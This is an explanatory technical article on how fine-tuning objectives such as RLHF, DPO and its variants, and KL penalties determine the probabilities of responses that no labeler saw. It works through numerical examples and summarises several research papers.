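# How fine-tuning objectives control the responses that no one labeled

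## How a few labels train a distribution over all possible responses

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model that has already learned to predict text so that it answers requests the way its developers want. In much of fine-tuning, people, or AI models standing in for them, label some responses to a prompt by recording which one they prefer, giving a rating, or marking each as accepted or rejected. Vastly more possible responses remain unlabeled. Training on the labeled responses also changes the probabilities of the unlabeled ones, and how it changes them depends on the training objective, which is the formula that training maximizes or minimizes.

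### Responses and their probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position the network computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it draws a special token that ends the response.

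The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if an answer consists of a word, a full stop and the end token, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.684. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, whose probabilities therefore sum to 1. Next-token probabilities that sum to 1 at each step do not guarantee this, because a model could have some chance of never producing the end token, and that share of the probability would belong to no finite response. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that many popular families of language models do not have this problem.

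Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others. Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt. Response A has probability 0.3, B has 0.2, C has 0.4999, and D, which is harmful, has 0.0001. A labeler has compared A with B and prefers A. Nobody has looked at C or D. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each whole response has its own logit, and that a training step lowers B's logit by 1 without changing the others. B's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.084. The other three probabilities grow by the same factor, about 1.14, so A reaches 0.343, C reaches 0.572, and D reaches 0.000114. C gains more than half of the probability B lost because C had the highest probability before the step.

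For small changes there is a general formula, which *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out:

Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j)

The change in a response's own logit is Δz_i. The sum is the average logit change over all responses, weighted by their probabilities, and it appears because the softmax rescales the probabilities to total 1. Adding the formula up over a set of responses shows that the set's total probability can change even if none of its logits do. *ExPO* (2025) shows that when one logit is lowered, every other response gains probability in proportion to its own probability times that of the lowered response. The same constraint applies in preference training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it by setting the combined probability of the preferred response, the dispreferred response, the next most likely response and all the remaining ones equal to 1.

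A real network computes every response's logit from shared weights instead of storing each one separately, so a training step aimed at B also changes the logits of A, C and D, by amounts that depend on the network. The probabilities of all responses still sum to 1.

### How many responses go without a label

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options at each position, so there are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible responses of exactly 200 tokens (a paragraph or two of English).

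Almost all of these are gibberish with negligible probability, so the figure overstates the practical problem. But even if only two tokens make sense at each position, there are 2^200 sensible responses, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If the two tokens are always equally likely, each of these responses has a probability of about 6 × 10^-61. Any particular long response is very improbable, even a good one, and the labeled responses to a prompt together usually have almost none of the probability. The four-response example is unrealistic in this respect, because A and B together have half.

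Labelers see very few of these possible responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for much later work. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, or at most about 300,000 responses in total. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) remarks that the responses outside such a pair cover almost the entire response space. Collecting more data of the same kind barely changes this. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used about a million preference pairs, but these were spread over many prompts, so each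 prompt still had only a couple of labeled responses.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models

Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a prompt x together with a good response y, written by a person or by another model, and minimize the loss

−log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model π assigns to y after the prompt x. Since the probability is a product over tokens, this loss is a sum of one term per token. The prompt's own tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions. Raising y's probability lowers the total for everything else, though the demonstration carries no information about which other responses ought to fall. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

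According to Lambert, comparisons work so well as training data because it is easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). The preferred response only has to be better than the other response, so it can still be incorrect.

To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeler preferring y_1 to y_2 is

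P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

The logistic function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from the comparisons. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that gives a single number, and minimize

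−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the preference pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

Once trained, the reward model can score any text, extrapolating from the labeled responses to ones that no labeler has seen. Ouyang and colleagues checked how well reward models predict people's choices by training them on some groups of labelers and testing them on another. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers from the training group agreed about 73% of the time, so there was not much room to do better. The test used new labelers but the same kind of model outputs, so it is weak evidence about scores for very different text.

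### The RLHF objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits a reward model and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well on it. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which this training starts, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference model, π_ref. For any response, the log-ratio

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

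measures how far training has moved it. The value is zero if the probability has not changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, combines the log-ratios of all responses into one number:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The weights in the sum are the trained model's own probabilities, so the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models generally changes its value. The sum has 10^1000 terms, too many to compute, so training code samples responses from the trained model and estimates the divergence from their log-ratios.

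RLHF then maximizes, over the prompts x in the training data,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses y drawn from the model π. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The term it multiplies is the KL penalty, which as of 2026 is the most common device for holding this kind of training in check, by Lambert's account.

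In the four-response example, let A have reward 1 and the others reward 0, and let β be 1. The reference model has an average reward of 0.3 and no penalty, for a total of 0.3. A model that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a penalty of log(1/0.3), about 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The model with the highest total answers A more often than the reference model does, but not always.

There is an exact formula for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as follows, drawing on earlier work:

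π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The number Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the result add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, bring the reward inside the logarithm by writing it as β log exp(r(x, y)/β). For each prompt the objective then becomes

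β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the trained model. The other term is never positive and is zero exactly when π equals π_opt. With β = 1 in the example, Z is about 1.515, so the highest possible total is log 1.515, or about 0.416.

The choice of β matters a great deal, as the same example shows at three settings:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
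|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (labeled, preferred) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.321 | 0.538 | 0.9999 |
| B (labeled, dispreferred) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.132 | 0.00003 |
| C (unlabeled) | 0 | 0.4999 | 0.485 | 0.330 | 0.00008 |
| D (unlabeled, harmful) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000097 | 0.000066 | 0.000000015 |

Within each column, the probabilities of B, C and D shrink by the same factor because the three responses have the same reward. In practice, a reward model would score C and D separately, and the formula would raise or lower their probabilities accordingly, without anyone labeling them.

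Computing Z(x) for a real model would again require summing over every possible response, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, reads the closed-form solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

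r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and with it goes the one quantity that nobody can compute. Substituting the log-ratios of the model in training into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

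averaged over the preference pairs. As before, π is the model in training, π_ref the frozen reference model, y_w and y_l the preferred and dispreferred responses to prompt x, σ the logistic function and β the strength of the tie to the reference model. Training needs nothing beyond the fixed set of pairs and the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Each step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down. The step's weight starts at one half and shrinks as the log-ratio of y_w rises above that of y_l, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more. In the table's β = 1 column, A has a log-ratio of 0.584 and B has one of −0.416. The gap is exactly 1, which equals the difference between their rewards, and the loss for the pair is about 0.313.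 Neither C nor D appears in the formula, so the loss does not determine their probabilities.

### Two gaps in the labels, and four ways to deal with them

Labels can be missing in two ways, and the mathematics above applies differently to each. First, a prompt in the data can have responses that no one labeled, like C and D. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so any probability that A and B gain in total must come from the unlabeled responses, and any they lose must go to them.

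The other gap consists of all responses to prompts outside the data. Each prompt has its own distribution that sums to 1, so changing the probability of A or B doesn't force any change in the answers to a different prompt. Training affects those answers only through the network's shared weights. Developers routinely rely on this effect. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly on prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of the training data. An intermediate case is a prompt that is used in training but has no human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage ran on 31,000 such prompts, and the reward model alone supplied the scores.

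Researchers have developed four broad ways to control the responses that nobody labeled. A KL penalty penalizes the model's distribution for moving away from the reference model's, on C and D as well as A and B. Training on on-policy samples, meaning responses the model generates at its current stage of training, provides feedback on C in about half of draws and on D in about one in ten thousand. If developers can name a bad output such as D in advance, they can lower its probability p directly, for instance with the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p), which falls as p falls. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) treats all the unlabeled responses to a prompt as a single item, the hyper response, and constrains its probability, which is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses.

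## Why the preference loss does not fix the probability of unlabeled responses

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and the dispreferred response, so multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor does not change it. A model can make both responses half as likely, or a thousand times less likely, and have the same loss. The loss also does not depend on which unlabeled responses gain the probability that the labeled ones lose.

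In the four-response example, if fine-tuning halves the probabilities of A and B, from 0.3 to 0.15 and from 0.2 to 0.1, and moves the freed 0.25 to D, the probability of this harmful response rises from 0.0001 to 0.2501. Both log-ratios equal −log 2, so their difference is still zero and the loss stays at its starting value of about 0.693. The table adds two other shifts in probability with the same loss. Its last column gives the RLHF objective, where higher is better, with β = 1 and the same rewards as before (1 for A and 0 for the others).

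| Distribution | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.693 | 0.300 |
| A and B halved, D gains | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.4999 | 0.2501 | 0.693 | −1.634 |
| A and B halved, C gains | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.7499 | 0.0001 | 0.693 | 0.019 |
| A and B times 1.9, C loses | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 | 0.693 | 0.075 |

The RLHF objective differs between the rows because the KL divergence has a term for every response. In the second row, D's term is 0.2501 × log 2501, or about 1.96. The DPO loss has no term for D. Four probabilities that sum to 1 have three degrees of freedom, and the DPO loss depends on only one, the ratio of A's probability to B's.

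Guo and colleagues call this property likelihood underdetermination. They point out that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, has the same limitation. Once the difference between the log-ratios is large, the loss does very little to raise the probability of a preferred response that has become rare. Developers often check how frequently a model gives the preferred response the higher log-ratio. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a good score on this check does not establish that the model's own responses have improved, since both labeled responses may have lost probability.

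### From a counterexample to a general construction

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the problem as a theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They proved that the models RLHF can produce from a preference dataset are a proper subset of the models that minimize the DPO loss on the same data. The half of the proof showing that every RLHF solution minimizes the DPO loss follows from how DPO is derived. An RLHF solution's log-ratios, multiplied by β, reproduce the reward model's score differences, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum.

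The other half of the argument requires a DPO solution that RLHF cannot produce. The paper's example has three responses and a single preference, for y1 over y2. The reference model gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y3. If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for y1 and y2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. The probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimize the loss, even though the trained model answers y3 nine times out of ten. RLHF cannot produce this model because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so the probability of y3 stays at zero.

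The counterexample depends on a reference probability of exactly zero for y3 and on an exact minimum, at which y2 also has probability zero. Softmax outputs are never exactly zero, so an ordinary language model meets neither condition. The first condition matters a great deal because, if every response has some reference probability, any model π with positive probabilities is the RLHF optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref), which fits the preference data exactly as well as π does. RLHF could then produce much the same bad model if its reward model gave y3 a very high score. In practice, RLHF gives y3 a definite score and weighs it against y3's reference probability, and DPO does neither.

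Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a similar result for reference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They also assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. Under these assumptions, a model minimizes the DPO loss exactly when every dispreferred response has probability zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however little. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to responses that never appear in the data. The dispreferred responses fall to zero because one label per pair looks like a preference of 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite difference in reward. According to Fisch and colleagues, raising β can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot change which solutions minimize the loss. Their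 result still describes a minimum that training approaches but never reaches.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that needs neither a zero in the reference model nor an infinite difference. The paper studies robots and other agents that act over many steps, and it shows that DPO is the special case of its method in which people compare single actions taken from the same starting point. In the construction, the log-probabilities of all possible responses form a column, and each comparison is a row of the same length, with 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the dispreferred response and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the column gives log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). The reference model only subtracts a fixed number from this difference, so it doesn't affect the argument.

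Stacking the rows gives a matrix X. Any change u to the log-probabilities that lies in the null space of X, meaning Xu = 0, leaves every difference, and therefore the entire loss, unchanged. For the comparison of A with B, the only row is (1, −1, 0, 0), so the null space consists of all linear combinations of (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Halving the probabilities of A and B and moving the freed probability to D corresponds to −log 2 times (1, 1, 0, 0) plus log 2501 times (0, 0, 0, 1). The coefficient for D has to be log 2501 because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues use the same construction in general, picking one response outside the data for each prompt and adjusting its probability to keep the total at 1.

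Each comparison removes at most one dimension from the null space, so a prompt with one comparison and 10^60 sensible responses still has a null space of about 10^60 dimensions. Suppose people compare two responses many times and prefer each half the time, and a third response never comes up. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize it.

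Hejna and colleagues also proposed a way to break such ties. They multiply the log-probability of the dispreferred behavior by a number between 0 and 1, so that lowering both log-probabilities equally raises the loss. This favors models that keep their probability on the labeled responses. The loss still doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided between C and D, since neither appears in the formula.

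### What happened in training

Xu and colleagues tested their theorem on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for both the model and the reward model. Their preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 in the reference model to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but RLHF kept their probabilities low, which the researchers credit to the KL penalty. DPO's increase may simply result from having only eight responses, since lowering the probabilities of a few dispreferred ones then frees a large share for the rest.

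They then used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They counted the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Meta's Llama-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The dataset's evaluation models scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

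| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| RLHF | 99.5% | 1.69 |

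Xu and colleagues attribute the weak result of plain DPO to a mismatch between the model and the data. The responses in SafeRLHF were not typical of the starting model, so most of the responses it was likely to write had no label. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses brings the model closer to the data. Iterative DPO brings the data closer to the model by generating new responses with the current model in each round and having a reward model label them. Both changes improved safety, as one would expect if unlabeled responses were the problem. But dropping the pairs of two unsafe responses also helped, at least partly because it removed noisy labels. The researchers did not measure the probabilities of unlabeled responses in this experiment, so its results can't separate the two causes.

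Their most extreme result came from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After one pass through pairs of correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless snippets of code, which neither the correct nor the incorrect programs would have taught it to write. A model with supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2%, and RLHF reached 22.4%. However, RLHF also used test results on its own programs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function.

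### The same loss from a penalty on labeled responses only

The usual derivation of DPO begins with a KL penalty that covers every response. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, showed that a much weaker penalty leads to the same loss. For each prompt, they maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ_{y in S} π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where S contains only the labeled responses to the prompt. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can bring no gain, so the objective must have the same rate of change for every response with positive probability. For a labeled response this rate is

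r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β

When the rates of y_w and y_l are equal, the last term cancels, and the difference between the two rewards equals β times the difference between the two log-ratios. RLHF's optimum yields the same equation, and substituting it into the reward model's loss gives exactly the DPO loss. The DPO loss therefore follows equally well from a problem in which nothing ties C and D to the reference model.

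That problem has strange solutions, which Pipano and colleagues work out in full. An unlabeled response carries no penalty, so its rate of change is simply its reward. All the probability that goes to unlabeled responses therefore goes to the one with the highest reward (or to several, if they tie), and the others drop to zero. If r_max is this highest reward, each labeled response ends at

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β) / e

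as long as these probabilities add up to less than 1. Otherwise the labeled responses take everything.

If a labeled response's reward is no higher than r_max, the exponential is at most 1, and the response ends with at most 1/e of its reference probability, or about 0.37. The factor 1/e comes from the penalty. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Each labeled response contributes π_ref(y|x) × t log t to the penalty, and t log t reaches its minimum, which is negative, at t = 1/e. Lowering a labeled response's probability from its reference value therefore reduces the penalty until t reaches 1/e. The full KL divergence also includes the unlabeled responses, which gain the probability that the labeled ones lose, and their terms always cancel or outweigh this reduction.

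Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the harmful response D a score of 1, the same as A, and gives B and C a score of 0, and that β = 1. With the full KL penalty, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.538 and D only 0.00018, because D's initial probability is so low. With the penalty on labeled responses only, A falls to 0.110, B to 0.027 and C to zero, while D rises to 0.863. In both cases the log-ratios of A and B differ by exactly 1, so the DPO loss is 0.313.

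The 37% bound assumes that some unlabeled response has a reward at least as high as the labeled one. Pipano and colleagues consider this assumption mild, given how few responses have labels, but it does not always hold. With the original rewards, where only A scores 1, the bound applies to B but not to A. A then stays at 0.3, B falls to 0.074, and C and D can share the remaining 0.626 in any proportion. The derivation also does not mean that DPO training solves the problem with the weaker penalty. Both problems lead to the same loss, so minimizing it cannot favor one set of solutions over the other.

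### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues used this result to modify the loss. They replaced t log t with a general function f(t), which turns the log-ratios in the DPO loss into values of the derivative f′(t). For the derivation to work, f′(t) must fall without limit as t approaches zero, which guarantees that the optimum gives every response some probability. To remove the bonus for lowering the probability of labeled responses, f must also have its lowest point at t = 1 or above. They call functions that meet this second condition displacement-resistant, after likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls even though the loss improves. The KL divergence does not meet the condition, because t log t is lowest at t = 0.37, and neither does χPO, an earlier alternative whose function is lowest at 0.57.

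Their own choice is f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its lowest point at exactly 1. The resulting method, SquaredPO, minimizes

−log σ( β (log t_w)/t_w − β (log t_l)/t_l )

where t_w and t_l are the values of t for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Compared with DPO, each log-ratio is now divided by t. When a response falls to half its reference probability its log-ratio counts double, and at a tenth it counts ten times as much, so β in effect grows as a labeled response becomes rarer. In the other direction, (log t)/t peaks at t = e, and raising the preferred response beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability no longer lowers the loss.

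In the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. DPO won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% after the same numbers of passes. On general benchmarks after one pass, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same, with 7.924 and 7.925 respectively on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale, and 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO.

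SquaredPO clearly withstands long training better, but its win rate of 51% is barely an improvement on the starting model. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so its best result may be higher. In their analysis, they proved that displacement resistance is necessary to prevent the fall, but not that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO still leaves the probabilities of unlabeled responses underdetermined. When A and B are both at half their reference probability, t is 0.5 for each, the two terms in the SquaredPO loss cancel, and the loss is 0.693 even with D at 0.2501. Any loss computed only from the probabilities of A and B has this limitation to some degree. It may fix the total probability of C and D, but not how that total is divided between them. Guo and colleagues' hyper response adds that total to the loss explicitly.

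### When DPO and RLHF agree

The two methods do agree under some conditions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, hold that they optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every preference pair satisfies

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

The condition holds unless the reference model favors the dispreferred response so strongly that the RLHF optimum still does. If the labeler had preferred B to A, with a reward difference of 1, the left side would be log(0.2/0.3), about −0.405. At β = 1 the right side is −1 and the condition holds. At β = 10 it is −0.1 and the condition fails, because the KL penalty is so strong that the RLHF optimum still favors A. Yang and colleagues warn that in such cases DPO training can lower its loss and still leave a model that favors the dispreferred response, because the loss rewards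 improvement over the reference model rather than the correct ranking itself.

"Equivalent" has a special meaning here, because the substitution that produces the DPO loss uses only the difference between two rewards and is valid whether or not the condition holds. The condition ensures that the RLHF optimum ranks each labeled pair as the labelers did, and it concerns only those pairs. In the original example, A is preferred to B, so the left side is positive and the condition holds for every β, yet the probability of D can still rise to 0.2501 without changing the loss. Yang and colleagues propose a repair that adds a margin to each pair, which also involves only labeled responses. It scored 32.6% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO.

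The loss can determine the probabilities of the unlabeled responses only if people compare those responses too. If people compared A with B, B with C and C with D, often enough to determine how strongly they prefer one to the other in each pair, the loss would fix three ratios and therefore all four probabilities. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if the procedure that picks responses for comparison gives every response a positive chance, the DPO loss, averaged over that procedure, has exactly one optimum. The underdetermination therefore comes from missing comparisons, not from the logistic form of the loss, and nearly all comparisons are missing when each prompt has only two labeled responses.

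### Permitted solutions and trained models

All of these results describe which models reach a given loss. Training starts from the reference model and moves in small steps, so it may never come near the bad solutions. For example, if each of the four responses has its own logit, a step on the DPO loss raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's and D's unchanged. When the log-ratios of A and B differ by 1, the probabilities are 0.443 for A, 0.109 for B, 0.448 for C and 0.00009 for D. As training continues, A's probability approaches 1 and D remains 4,999 times less likely than C, so this kind of training does not reach the solution where D has a probability of 0.2501.

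Real training doesn't reach exact minima. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists the reasons, including early stopping, limits on what the network can represent, and rounding errors. This equally weakens the case against DPO based on its worst minima and the assurance that DPO inherits RLHF's optimum, because both are claims about exact minima over all possible models.

There is some evidence that β restrains DPO in practice, despite the missing penalty. Asadi and colleagues trained the open model Zephyr-7B with several values of β, sampled 32 responses per test prompt from each trained model, and used them to estimate the KL divergence. The divergence was smaller when β was larger. They suggest that training does little to move probability to responses very different from the labeled ones. The logits of responses similar to the labeled ones still move, because the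 network shares weights across responses, and the loss alone does not determine by how much.

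## Keeping the model close to a reference model

The KL penalty in RLHF also covers the unlabeled responses C and D, which the DPO loss leaves out. Each response adds a term π log(π/π_ref), which is infinite if the trained model sometimes gives that response and the reference model never does. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the KL divergence is therefore finite only if anything with probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero under the trained model.

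This penalty is attractive for safety because developers do not need a list of harms. It depends only on how unusual an output is for the reference model, so a harmful output that nobody has thought of receives the same penalty as a familiar one with the same reference probability.

Other measures of distance lack this property. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares the KL divergence with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. In the four-response example, moving 0.01 of probability from C to either A or D produces a total variation distance of 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.0003 for the move to A and 0.037 for the move to D, nearly 140 times as much. The paper proves that under a cap on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected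 reward become more likely, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. Those actions may be harmful if the reward is wrong.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum of the RLHF objective, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior belief about which responses are suitable, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. The less likely a response was under the reference model, the more reward it needs to become common.

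Training without the penalty can become unstable. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on dialogue and programming tasks. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then suddenly dropped while the KL divergence rose sharply. With a KL penalty, training stayed stable, but the reward leveled off early.

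### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is known as the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's outputs:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log [π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The two react very differently to the same change in the four-response example:

| Change from the reference model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
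|---|---|---|
| D rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, C loses | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| D rises to 0.2501, A and B halve | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| D falls to zero, the others grow in proportion | 0.0001 | infinite |
| C falls to zero, the others grow in proportion | 0.69 | infinite |

Reverse KL penalizes the model for adding outputs that the reference model rarely gives, while forward KL penalizes it for losing outputs that the reference model does give. Reverse KL is better for keeping D rare, because forward KL would penalize removing D altogether.

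*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL in a simulation. The reference distribution is a bell curve, and the trained model draws 5% of its outputs from a new cluster far outside it. When the remaining outputs had a small, harmless drift, the new cluster raised the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. With a larger drift, the reverse KL rose only from 2.000 to 2.624, so ordinary changes can partly hide the new outputs. Both divergences were proportional to how often the new outputs occurred, so a very rare cluster would barely change either.

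### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied the two formulas that training code usually uses to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. K1 adds up the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), over the tokens of a response. K3 uses the inverse ratio, r = π_ref/π, for each token and adds up r − 1 − log r.

Suppose there are only two tokens. The trained model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.75. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Both estimators average 0.144, the true KL divergence. Their averages match because r, the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's, averages exactly 1 over the trained model's samples. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample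 to sample.

Training needs the gradient of the divergence as well as its value, and the estimators can give the wrong gradient. When the weights change, the average estimate changes because each sample's estimate changes and because the chance of drawing that sample changes. If developers add the estimate to the loss, standard software computes only the first effect. If they subtract it from the reward, the algorithm accounts only for the second.

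The changes in the K1 estimates average to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but on average it applies no penalty when added to the loss. K3 gives a biased gradient in both places. In the loss, its gradient matches that of a forward KL divergence computed token by token on the text the trained model has written so far.

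Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models, on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | biased, resembles forward KL | stable |

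K1 in the reward also gave better final models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. OpenAI put the penalty in the reward when it trained InstructGPT. DeepSeek popularized K3 in the loss with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Many recent recipes intended to use reverse KL therefore use something closer to forward KL, which penalizes new outputs less (see the table of changes above).

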